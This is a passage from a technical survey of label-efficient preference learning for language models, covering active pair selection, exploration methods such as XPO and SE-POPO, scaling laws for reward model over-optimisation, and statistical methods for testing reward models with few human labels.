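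In each round, Lin and colleagues generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and labelled 50 of the 3,000 pairs. ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than random selection and two other methods on two datasets and three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. One of the other methods was the large-margin rule that Oh and colleagues tested, which did worse than random selection on Llama 2. But ActiveDPO's advantage sometimes disappeared by the last round, and Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to perform more alike on noisy data and with larger models. The same reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, so the results don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

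The best pairs also depended on the model. The team fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2B on different examples and then trained each on the same three preference datasets. The dataset that worked best for one copy was the worst for the other. A seed set that a developer selects for one model may therefore be a poor choice for its successor.

### Why fresh responses make later labels more useful

A developer who can label only the starting policy's responses needs on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case, where C is the starting policy's coverage number and ε is the tolerated error in the weights. Kim and colleagues proved this lower bound and also analyse the case where the policy generates new pairs for each round of labelling.

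Suppose the policy's weights are within a distance r of the target. After another round with n new labels, the remaining error is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,C(r)}{n}}$$

where C(r) is the coverage number at that distance and a stands for the other constants. In the worst case, C(r) can be as large as e^(2r). A policy closer to the target produces better-covered responses, so the same number of labels reduces the error further.

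For example, suppose r starts at 3 and each batch is large enough that √(a/n) is 0.05. With C(r) = e^(2r), the bound on the error falls to 1.0 after the first batch, then to 0.14, 0.057 and 0.053 after the next three. If all four batches came from the starting policy, the bound would be 0.50, and reaching 0.053 would take about 360 batches.

More generally, if the starting policy is at most a distance R from the target, fresh responses reduce the total number of labels from order C/ε² to the larger of C·ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², ignoring factors for the dimension and the noise. The first batch still needs order C labels, because coverage can't improve until the policy has learned from some labels. The analysis also assumes that the policy is linear and that the target policy's responses vary in every direction.

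The batch size needed for a given proportional improvement is largest at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the policy needs precision. Yang and colleagues found that spending more of the labelling budget in early rounds worked better than saving it for later ones, which is consistent with needing large batches at the beginning.

Optimal design can remove the dependence on C. Kim and colleagues propose taking half of each batch from the current policy and half from a design fixed before training. Two rounds and on the order of dR²/ε² labels are then enough. But this method requires computing a separate design over the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for free text unless the developer first narrows the responses to a short list.

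### Looking for responses the policy rarely gives

New responses don't help if the policy never produces a good one. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with one prompt and two responses, where the starting policy almost never gives the better response. With constant probability, online DPO stays well below the best policy for as many as ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. That is 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

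Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

Each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with a response ỹ from the starting policy. Minimising this term therefore makes responses from the starting policy less probable and shifts probability to others. The policy improves straight away if those other responses are good, and if they are bad, the next update uses the labels to correct this.

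XPO's guarantee holds even if the starting policy has poor coverage, but the number of labels it requires grows exponentially with the reward range. If rewards vary by at most R_max, that number includes a factor of e^(4R_max), which is about 485 million when R_max is 5. Xie and colleagues regarded this kind of exponential growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show that the number of labels needed does not have to grow exponentially with the range of rewards. That growth comes from comparing good responses with bad ones. A response 5 points better than its opponent wins 99.3% of the time, and one 6 points better wins 99.8%. Against an opponent as good as the first response, the two would win 50% and 73% of the time. Telling the two responses apart takes about 60 times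 as many labels with the weaker opponent.

Their method, SE-POPO, therefore keeps improving the opponent:

1. Use the starting policy as the opponent.
2. Train a new policy on comparisons with the opponent's responses. The training includes a bonus for a high predicted win rate, not for a high predicted reward.
3. Make the trained policy the new opponent and repeat, for about R_max stages in total.

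While the opponent is much worse than the best policy, each stage raises the reward by at least a constant amount. Once the opponent is nearly as good as the best policy, differences in win rate reveal differences in reward. The number of labels is of order d·R_max⁷/ε², ignoring logarithms and a term for the size of the reward class. At R_max = 5, the factor R_max⁷ is 78,125, which is far too large to use as a budget but thousands of times smaller than XPO's. The proof assumes that the preference probability, not the reward, is linear in the features.

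The experimental gains were much smaller than this difference suggests. After three rounds of training on Llama 3 8B, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which adds no exploration bonus. On AlpacaEval 2.0, their length-controlled win rates were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%, respectively.

A separate test supports the explanation about weak opponents. When iterative DPO took both responses from the current policy, its average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 between the second and third rounds. When one response came from the starting policy, it rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. (The paper's table swaps the two third-round figures, which contradicts its text and its main results.)

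### Matching the comparison to the uncertainty

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, find a different flaw in VPO, another method with an exploration bonus. Suppose response A has a reward of 1, and B and C have a reward of 0. If VPO measures uncertainty relative to A, both B and C look promising because nobody has compared them with A. The policy therefore generates B and C, and annotators compare them with each other, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how either compares with A. Li and Yan prove that this can continue for exponentially many rounds.

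Li and Yan also prove that using a fixed opponent, as in XPO, can waste comparisons for a very long time when the opponent is much worse than the current policy. They instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measure uncertainty relative to the latest policy. The resulting bound is polynomial in all the parameters, but they prove it only for a single prompt with a limited number of responses.

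In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the design matrix in online training. Their exploration bonus contains √(zᵀV⁻¹z), so it is larger for pairs that past comparisons cover poorly. They compute the features from a frozen copy of the policy, which takes less compute than ActiveDPO's gradients, and they report better results than several existing methods. Their regret bound requires new comparisons to keep covering every direction in feature space, a condition that may not hold when an important topic is rare.

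An exploration bonus isn't always necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, total loss can grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds, even if the policy is based only on current estimates. This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' example because a weak penalty can make the constant in front of the logarithm very large.

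### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, maths and many other topics, and used 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. They simulated the annotators with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. They converted its scores into Bradley-Terry probabilities and sampled each choice from them, so the labels were noisy.

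To estimate uncertainty, the team attached 100 extra scoring heads to the reward model. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks to the main score, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. Training pushes the second network to cancel the first on comparisons like the labelled ones, so the heads make similar predictions there and different predictions elsewhere. The heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

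The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Take 64 prompts and generate sixteen responses to each, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. For each pair, compute the probability of choosing the first response under each of the 100 heads. Request a label on the pair for which these probabilities have the greatest variance.
3. Update the reward model and the extra heads on the 64 new labels.
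4. Update the policy on the same prompts, using the labelled pair and the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.
5. Take another 64 prompts without labels, generate sixteen responses to each, and update the policy on two pairs per prompt, chosen by predicted reward.

The variance in step 2 distinguishes pairs the reward model hasn't learned to judge from true toss-ups. If all the heads predict 50%, the variance is zero. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16. A rule based on the average margin would treat these pairs alike, although a label is much more informative in the second case. In one example, where the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

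For the policy updates, the training signal is the predicted probability that a response wins, minus one half, plus a small positive nudge. The algorithm uses every pair in both orders. If one response has a 90% predicted chance of winning and the nudge is, for illustration, 0.01, that response gets a signal of 0.41 and the other gets −0.39. Without the nudge, the signals would be 0.40 and −0.40, and performance collapsed after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

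Step 5 uses the prompt pool directly. Half of the prompts in each round of policy updates have no preference labels, so the reward model supplies all of their training signal. Asghari and colleagues don't report a run without this step, so we can't tell how much it contributed. They tried training the policy without a reward model, but that version was not competitive.

### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

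With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The offline version collected every label on the starting policy's responses, fitted the reward model once and then trained the policy. The tenfold gain therefore combines the benefits of fresh responses, continual updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs. Online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training, so selection accounts for only part of the gain. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so the experiment measures how quickly a policy learns the simulator's preferences and doesn't show how well it would please people.

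The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold gain is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rate of each method and extended both curves until a million labels for their algorithm matched a billion for offline RLHF. That is 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in their offline comparison. The curves have the form

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted separately for each method. Both win rates therefore approach 100% eventually, and the gain grows as a power of n. To rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, it has to grow roughly like n^1.18. If it grew like √n instead, the gain at a million labels would be about 71. A modest error in the fitted curves could therefore change the projection by more than a factor of ten.

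Using real annotators would also add delays. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each batch depends on the answers to the previous one. Yang and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 and Claude collected preference labels in weekly batches. At that pace, 313 rounds would take six years. A developer would need annotators who respond continuously or much larger batches, but larger batches would mean choosing pairs using less recent answers. Scheid and colleagues chose to plan every comparison in advance partly because waiting for each answer is impractical.

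The algorithm also takes prompts in random order and selects only the responses. Asghari and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 10,000 was a drug-dose question, 20,000 labels would include about two such questions, however well the algorithm chose the responses. ActiveDPO chooses prompts and responses together, but in its experiments it had only 1,000 prompts to choose from in each round.

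## Measured gains as labels and prompts increase

Researchers have measured how much a policy improves with more labels almost entirely by using gold reward models in place of human annotators, who would be very expensive. Each dataset size needs its own training labels, and evaluating the resulting policy takes many more judgements.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised GPT-3 policies against them. As the learned reward rose, the gold reward rose at first and then fell as the policy became over-optimised.

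They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, K. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. For a system that generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one (best-of-N), K is ln N − (N−1)/N, or 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. With d = √K, the gain in gold reward closely followed

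$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first and β how soon the reward model's errors catch up. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula. Choosing among 16 responses then gains 0.99. The peak is 1.25, at about 1,400 responses, and choosing among more than that lowers the gold reward. Gao and his co-authors settled on the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true reward.

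Random error alone doesn't explain the fall in gold reward. If the learned reward were the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward would rise half as much as the learned reward and never decline. So the learned reward must have other errors, such as flaws that the policy exploits more as training continues. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't raise the peak gold reward in these experiments. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

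They also varied the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The gains came from new labels rather than extra training steps, since training for four passes over the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The threshold of 2,000 applies to old models and noiseless labels, so it isn't a reliable guide for a developer today. More labels also reduced over-optimisation, but the team found no simple formula relating α and β to the size of the dataset.

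### An upper limit on the gain from M comparisons

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain in reward grows roughly like √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence from the starting policy.

Their theory treats the task as choosing from a very large collection of possible responses. Each response has its own reward, which is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. Annotators compare M pairs, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the future prompt. The policy then sees the labels and the prompt and chooses a response. On average, its gain over the starting policy is at most

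$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The divergence K limits the gain because it limits how far a policy can shift probability towards good responses. The starting policy chooses without information about the rewards, so its responses are average. A standard inequality shows that a shift with divergence K raises the expected reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-N selection with perfect scores comes close to this limit when N is large, because its divergence is about ln N and the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

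M limits how well the policy can do because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about other responses, so the policy can only treat them as average. It can't do better than pick the best labelled response that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM labelled responses suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m).

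Aouad and his co-authors show that a policy can nearly reach this limit by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which uses no more than M comparisons. If the labels are noiseless, these comparisons give the full ranking. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons each one wins gives almost the same result once M is large. The policy then has about p√(2M) ranked responses to choose from instead of 2pM. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so the gain falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about √2 in large samples.

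The theory also suggests letting a policy move until its divergence K is about ln(pM). Ten times as many labels would justify an extra 2.3 units of divergence, which in best-of-N sampling means generating ten times as many responses. Developers can't apply the rule directly, because nobody knows p for real prompts.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that rewards are independent, since reward models are useful only because a label on one response helps predict the rewards of others. If the reward depended on a single normally distributed feature, one noiseless comparison would show whether people want more or less of it. Picking the best of 8,192 responses would then gain about 3.8σ on any prompt, but the formula allows at most 1.5σ for M = 1. The theorem therefore doesn't limit a reward model that generalises well, and experiments are needed to show whether real ones improve as slowly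 as the formula implies.

### From 600 comparisons to 300,000

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot site, generated 600 responses to each with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They then trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

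The team evaluated the reward models by generating 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recording the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached for any N. They also tried tilting, which reweights the same responses to approximate the result of reinforcement learning with the usual penalty, but they didn't train a policy.

For each setting, they fitted four curves to the results at ten dataset sizes. The table shows R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

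| Reward model | Labels | Selection | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

√ln M fit well in all ten settings, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992, even though the rewards broke the theory's assumptions. The gold scores were skewed rather than normal in the four prompts the team examined. In the noisy settings, a third of the labels contradicted the gold reward model.

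The evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for √ln M specifically. In several settings ln M fits almost as well, and with the smallest reward model and noisy labels it fits slightly better. With noiseless labels, the advantage of √ln M was statistically significant for both larger models but not for the smallest. If the two curves agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total improvement, which is too little for ten measurements to detect reliably. The table of fits doesn't include a power of M smaller than ½ or a curve that levels off.

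### What ten times as many labels buys

Under the square-root-logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in labels adds a little less than the one before.

| Comparisons | √ln M | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.83 | – |
| 30,000 | 3.21 | 0.38 |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 0.34 |
| 3,000,000 | 3.86 | 0.31 |

Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by 11%, but the gain in reward need not rise by the same percentage, because the fitted curves include a constant. The last 270,000 comparisons account for a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000, and the first 30,000 account for the rest. Returns were also low in the SSPO experiments, and in the Skywork project until the team corrected its labels.

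These figures don't isolate the effect of labels. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered 1,000. The reward model also took one training step for every 600 comparisons, so the number of steps grew from 1 to 500. The extra steps probably don't explain the gains, given the earlier finding that repeated passes don't help, but the extra prompts might. If 30 comparisons per prompt would have worked nearly as well as 300, a developer could have reached almost the same result with 30,000 labels on the same 1,000 prompts.

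### More prompts or more comparisons per prompt

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between labelling more prompts and collecting more comparisons on each. Lee and colleagues' bounds for numerical ratings favour many prompts when preferences vary between prompts in complicated ways. Reading time partly offsets this advantage, because annotators can make a second comparison faster when they have already read the prompt. But judging too many responses at once can tire them. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected two responses per prompt, instead of the four in its predecessor, to reduce the mental effort and improve the ratings.

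The most direct test of the trade-off comes from search engines. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) kept the total number of relevance labels constant and trained search models with one relevant passage for every query, two for half of the queries, three for a third, or four for a quarter. The ranking of the top results was best with one passage for every query and got worse as the labels were concentrated on fewer queries. The paper recommends covering more queries when labels are expensive. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because a relevance label isn't a preference between two responses and a language model supplied the labels.

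For test sets, by contrast, the evidence favours adding responses per prompt over adding prompts. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied how well a reward model's accuracy on a test set predicts the performance of the trained policy. They trained ten reward models with different shares of their labels reversed, and used each in turn as the gold reward model for the others. With the total number of responses held constant, additional responses per prompt generally improved the prediction more than additional prompts did, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. With the number of noisy comparisons held constant, additional responses per prompt helped to predict best-of-N results, with quickly diminishing returns, and made little difference for PPO. The best balance of prompts and responses can differ between testing and training because a test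 set has to show whether the reward model can rank the candidates for one prompt, whereas training has to teach it about all kinds of prompts.

### Showing annotators more candidates

Developers can also generate several candidates for a prompt and record only one comparison, between the best candidate and a random other one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* shows that increasing the number of candidates, N, widens the margins in the learned reward, which makes ranking mistakes less likely. But the chosen responses are then nearly all excellent, so the dataset contains few comparisons between middling responses.

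In simulations, large values of N worked best with few labels, but N = 2 did as well or better with 8,192 or more. At 131,072 labels, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. The paper also tested real prompts from UltraFeedback, with labels from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and a linear reward model on frozen Llama features. On these prompts, 2,048 comparisons with 16 candidates gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with two, but required twice as many generated responses. Small values of N caught up with large ones in this test as the number of labels increased, but didn't overtake them.

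The paper concludes that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce, but this may not save any human effort. The paper estimates that finding the best of N candidates takes about log₂N comparisons, or four for 16 candidates, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons in total. Building the smaller dataset this way would require 30,720 human choices, almost four times as many as the larger one. The advice makes sense if annotators can pick the best candidate at a glance, as the paper suggests for images. If they have to compare long answers in pairs, the developer would do better to train on all of the annotators' choices.

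### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators could also compare responses to two different prompts, for example an answer about South Africa and a limerick, judging each by how well it serves its own prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that this produces more accurate labels. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators often choose the worse one. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in reward.

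They calculate how often the label favours the better response when rewards are normally distributed. If the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the label is right 67.5% of the time. If the average reward also varies between prompts by the same amount, this rises to 72.5% for pairs from different prompts. They prove that pairing responses from different prompts never lowers average label accuracy when each prompt's rewards follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape.

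They then trained small reward models on fixed text features, using 40,000 labels from a gold reward model, with noise added. The responses came from six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts came from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. When they used the learned reward to pick the best of 500 responses, training on pairs of responses to different prompts gave higher gold rewards than training on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

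Two further experiments suggest that pairing across prompts helps because responses to the same prompt are often too similar in reward. Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt with the gold reward model and paired the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these similar pairs often failed to improve on the language model's ordinary responses, and pairing across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst instead, the advantage of pairing across prompts mostly disappeared. Random pairs were about as close in reward as the similar ones, so the problem probably affects ordinary datasets.

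A gold reward model scores every response on one scale, so it can compare any two, even from different prompts, but people may disagree about whether a decent limerick is better than a decent factual answer. Some of the information in each label also goes towards learning the overall level of each prompt's scores, which a policy doesn't need. That information could still be useful to a developer who labels the pool with a single threshold, as SSPO does.

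### Improving the pairs without adding more

Some of the gains that seem to come from adding labels may come from choosing them better. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on preferences from AI judges. They varied the prompts, responses and judging method separately while keeping the number of pairs constant, usually at 30,000.

The best results came from prompts on which different models' responses received similar scores, and from pairs in which the judge scored one response 2 or 3 points above the other on a scale from 0 to 9. These pairs beat those with a 1-point difference by an average of 1.3 points across the benchmarks, and those with a difference of 4 or more by 5.4. Pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 beat pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points. As with SSPO, part of this last effect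 may come from imitating good answers.

In the final comparison, all the versions used 14,000 pairs. Ordinary pairs raised the average score from 34.0 to 40.4, and improved judging and selection raised it to 45.7. Better pairs therefore added 5.3 points, almost as much as the 6.4 points gained from ordinary pairs.

The finding about prompts seems to conflict with the experiments of Sun and colleagues, where similar pairs failed. Noise in the labels may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues added random errors, which are most common on close pairs, whereas *AIR* used an AI judge that scored each response separately, and kept only pairs with different scores. A developer can't easily select pairs this way with human labels, because the judge had to score eight responses per prompt before anyone knew which pairs to keep.

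### Logarithms and power laws

The square-root-logarithmic law seems to contradict the curve that Asghari and colleagues fitted to online collection, in which the gap between the win rate and 100% shrinks as a power of the number of labels. But the two curves measure success differently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of w against the starting policy corresponds to a reward lead of ln(w/(1−w)). Applying this to their curve gives

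$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w}=\ln\!\left(2\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{b}-1\right)\approx b\ln n+\text{constant}$$

for large n. With a = 1,000 and b = 0.25, for illustration, the win rate is 72% at 10,000 labels, 84% at 100,000 and 91% at a million. The corresponding reward leads are 0.94, 1.67 and 2.33, so each tenfold increase adds about 0.7. The conversion is only approximate, because w averages over prompts with different leads.

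On the scale of rewards, then, the power law is close to a logarithmic law, and a logarithmic law fits Aouad and colleagues' data almost as well as √ln M does. The online results differ in how much each tenfold increase in labels adds. Asghari and colleagues project that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones, which requires the exponent b to be about 2.2 times as large for online collection as for offline. Fresh responses might have this effect, because they improve coverage. Aouad and colleagues' results don't test this, because they sampled every response from a fixed policy.

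An experiment of feasible size could test the projection. If it is right, 100,000 online labels should match about 6.7 million offline ones. If the advantage grows only as the square root of the number of labels, the same 100,000 should match about 2.2 million. Simulating either number of labels is practical, but Asghari and colleagues had 200,000 training prompts and collected one choice on each. Reaching 6.7 million would take either 6.5 million new prompts or about 34 comparisons per prompt, and the two approaches could give different results.

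The experiment should therefore vary the prompts and the comparisons separately. For example, it could divide 300,000 comparisons among 1,000, 10,000 or 300,000 prompts, once with responses from the starting policy and once with responses from the policy as it improves. Each run should train a policy and record its gold reward and win rate. Fitting the curves to the smaller runs and predicting the larger ones in advance, as the OpenAI team did for best-of-N in 2022, would be a stricter test than comparing R² values. At least a few runs should use human annotators, because both existing curves are based on simulated labels.

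## Checking a reward model with few labels

A developer also needs labels to find out whether a reward model works. The usual test is accuracy on held-out comparisons. If the model predicts a share p of people's choices on n independent test comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a reward model with 75% accuracy, the uncertainty in that figure is 8.5 percentage points either way with 100 labelled comparisons and 2.7 with 1,000. The number of prompts in the pool doesn't affect this uncertainty.

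Checking each kind of prompt separately takes many more labels. If a developer divides 1,000 test comparisons evenly among ten kinds, each accuracy is uncertain by about 8.5 points either way, and reducing that to 2.7 points takes 10,000 comparisons in total. Chance differences between kinds also become easy to mistake for real ones. With 100 comparisons per kind, a reward model that is 75% accurate on all ten would typically score about 68% on its worst and 82% on its best. To have a 95% chance that all ten intervals contain the true accuracies, the developer must widen each interval to about 12 points either way.

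Comparing two reward models takes fewer labels if both are tested on the same pairs, because pairs on which they agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose one model is 75% accurate, the other is 77% accurate, and they disagree on 10% of pairs. For the 95% interval around the 2-point difference to exclude zero, a shared test set needs about 960 labelled pairs, while separate test sets need about 3,500 each.

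The formula becomes unreliable for very small tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) provides software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, for fewer than 100 items. With 12 correct predictions out of 15, the Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, ranges from 55% to 93%.

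Noisy test labels also make a reward model look less accurate than it is. If annotators pick the better response 84% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a measured accuracy of 75% means the model picks the better response about 87% of the time. The correction also increases the uncertainty. For a test of 100 comparisons, it rises from 8.5 percentage points to 12.5.

### Dividing a small seed set

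Developers need labels for training, calibration and the final test. Calibration here covers every choice made after training, such as which version to keep or how far to trust an AI judge. Using the same labels for calibration and testing makes the result look better than it is. For example, if 20 reward models are each 75% accurate and a developer tests them on 100 comparisons, the highest measured accuracy will average about 83%, assuming their chance errors are independent. Arawjo finds that tools for building AI judges rarely separate the labels that shape the judge from the labels that validate it.

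With 1,000 labels, a developer could train on 600, calibrate on 200 and test on 200, which leaves an uncertainty of 6 points. Cross-validation lets the developer test on all 1,000. The developer divides the labels into five parts, trains five models that each leave out one part, and tests each model on the part it didn't see. This reduces the uncertainty to about 2.7 points, or slightly more because the five models share training data. Any calibration must use only the four training parts. All comparisons on one prompt should also go into the same part, so that no model is tested on prompts it saw in training.

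Calibration doesn't have to slow learning much. In their work on regression with pseudo-labels, Su and colleagues use a separate validation set to choose how much weight to give the pseudo-labels, with zero as one of the options. If the number of possible weights is fixed and the training and validation sets are of similar size, the error shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary training on labels.

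The test comparisons should be a random sample of the pairs the developer cares about. Active selection favours uncertain or unusual pairs, so accuracy on them is a poor estimate of accuracy across the whole pool. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops valid statistics for ranking language models when earlier answers determine which models people compare next.

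### Prediction-powered inference

An AI judge can make a small test more precise even if it is biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the basic method for any kind of machine prediction. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a reward model agrees with people on a million pairs from the pool, and can afford 500 human labels:

1. The AI judge picks a response in each of the million pairs. The reward model agrees with the judge on 80% of them.
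2. People label 500 pairs drawn at random. On these, the reward model agrees with the judge 82% of the time and with people 74% of the time, so the judge overstates its accuracy by 8 points.
3. The developer subtracts 8 points from 80% and gets 72%.

The human labels alone would have given 74%. The estimate is lower because the judge's verdicts suggest that the 500 pairs were slightly easier for the reward model than the rest of the pool.

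Let s be 1 if the reward model agrees with the person and 0 if it doesn't, and let s̃ be the same score with the judge in place of the person. The estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{\text{pool}}\tilde s-\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}(\tilde s-s),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s-s)}{n}$$

where N is the number of pool pairs. The second sum, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, removes the judge's average error whatever its cause. If the judge and people disagree on 16% of the 500 pairs, the uncertainty is 3.4 points, against 3.8 for the human labels alone.

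The judge must not have been trained on the 500 human labels, because its errors on them would then be unusually small. If the developer has to train the judge on the seed set, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a form of cross-validation that gives more stable intervals than a single split. A judge that supplied the reward model's training labels is also a poor choice, because the reward model will agree with it almost everywhere, so the judge's verdicts will reveal little about where the reward model fails.

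### Why a larger pool stops helping

The basic method can do worse than human labels alone if the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ on the judge's contribution:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar s_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\big(\bar{\tilde s}_{\text{pool}}-\bar{\tilde s}_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

At λ = 0, this is the average of the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the basic method. Let σ² and σ̃² be the variances of s and s̃, and ρ their correlation. Then

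$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac1n\left[\sigma^2-2\lambda\rho\sigma\tilde\sigma+\lambda^2\tilde\sigma^2\left(1+\frac nN\right)\right]$$

This is smallest at λ = ρσ/(σ̃(1 + n/N)), where it equals

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}\quad\text{as }N\to\infty$$

An estimate from human labels alone has variance σ²/n, so it would need 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels to be equally precise. In the example above, ρ is 0.55 and the best weight is 0.63. The estimate becomes 72.7%, with an uncertainty of 3.2 points. Human labels alone would give the same precision with about 720 labels instead of 500.

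The table shows this multiplier for 1,000 human labels and pools of different sizes.

| Pairs scored by the judge | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 1.68 |
| 10,000 | 1.29 | 1.80 | 3.79 |
| 100,000 | 1.33 | 1.94 | 5.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.24 |
| Unlimited | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 |

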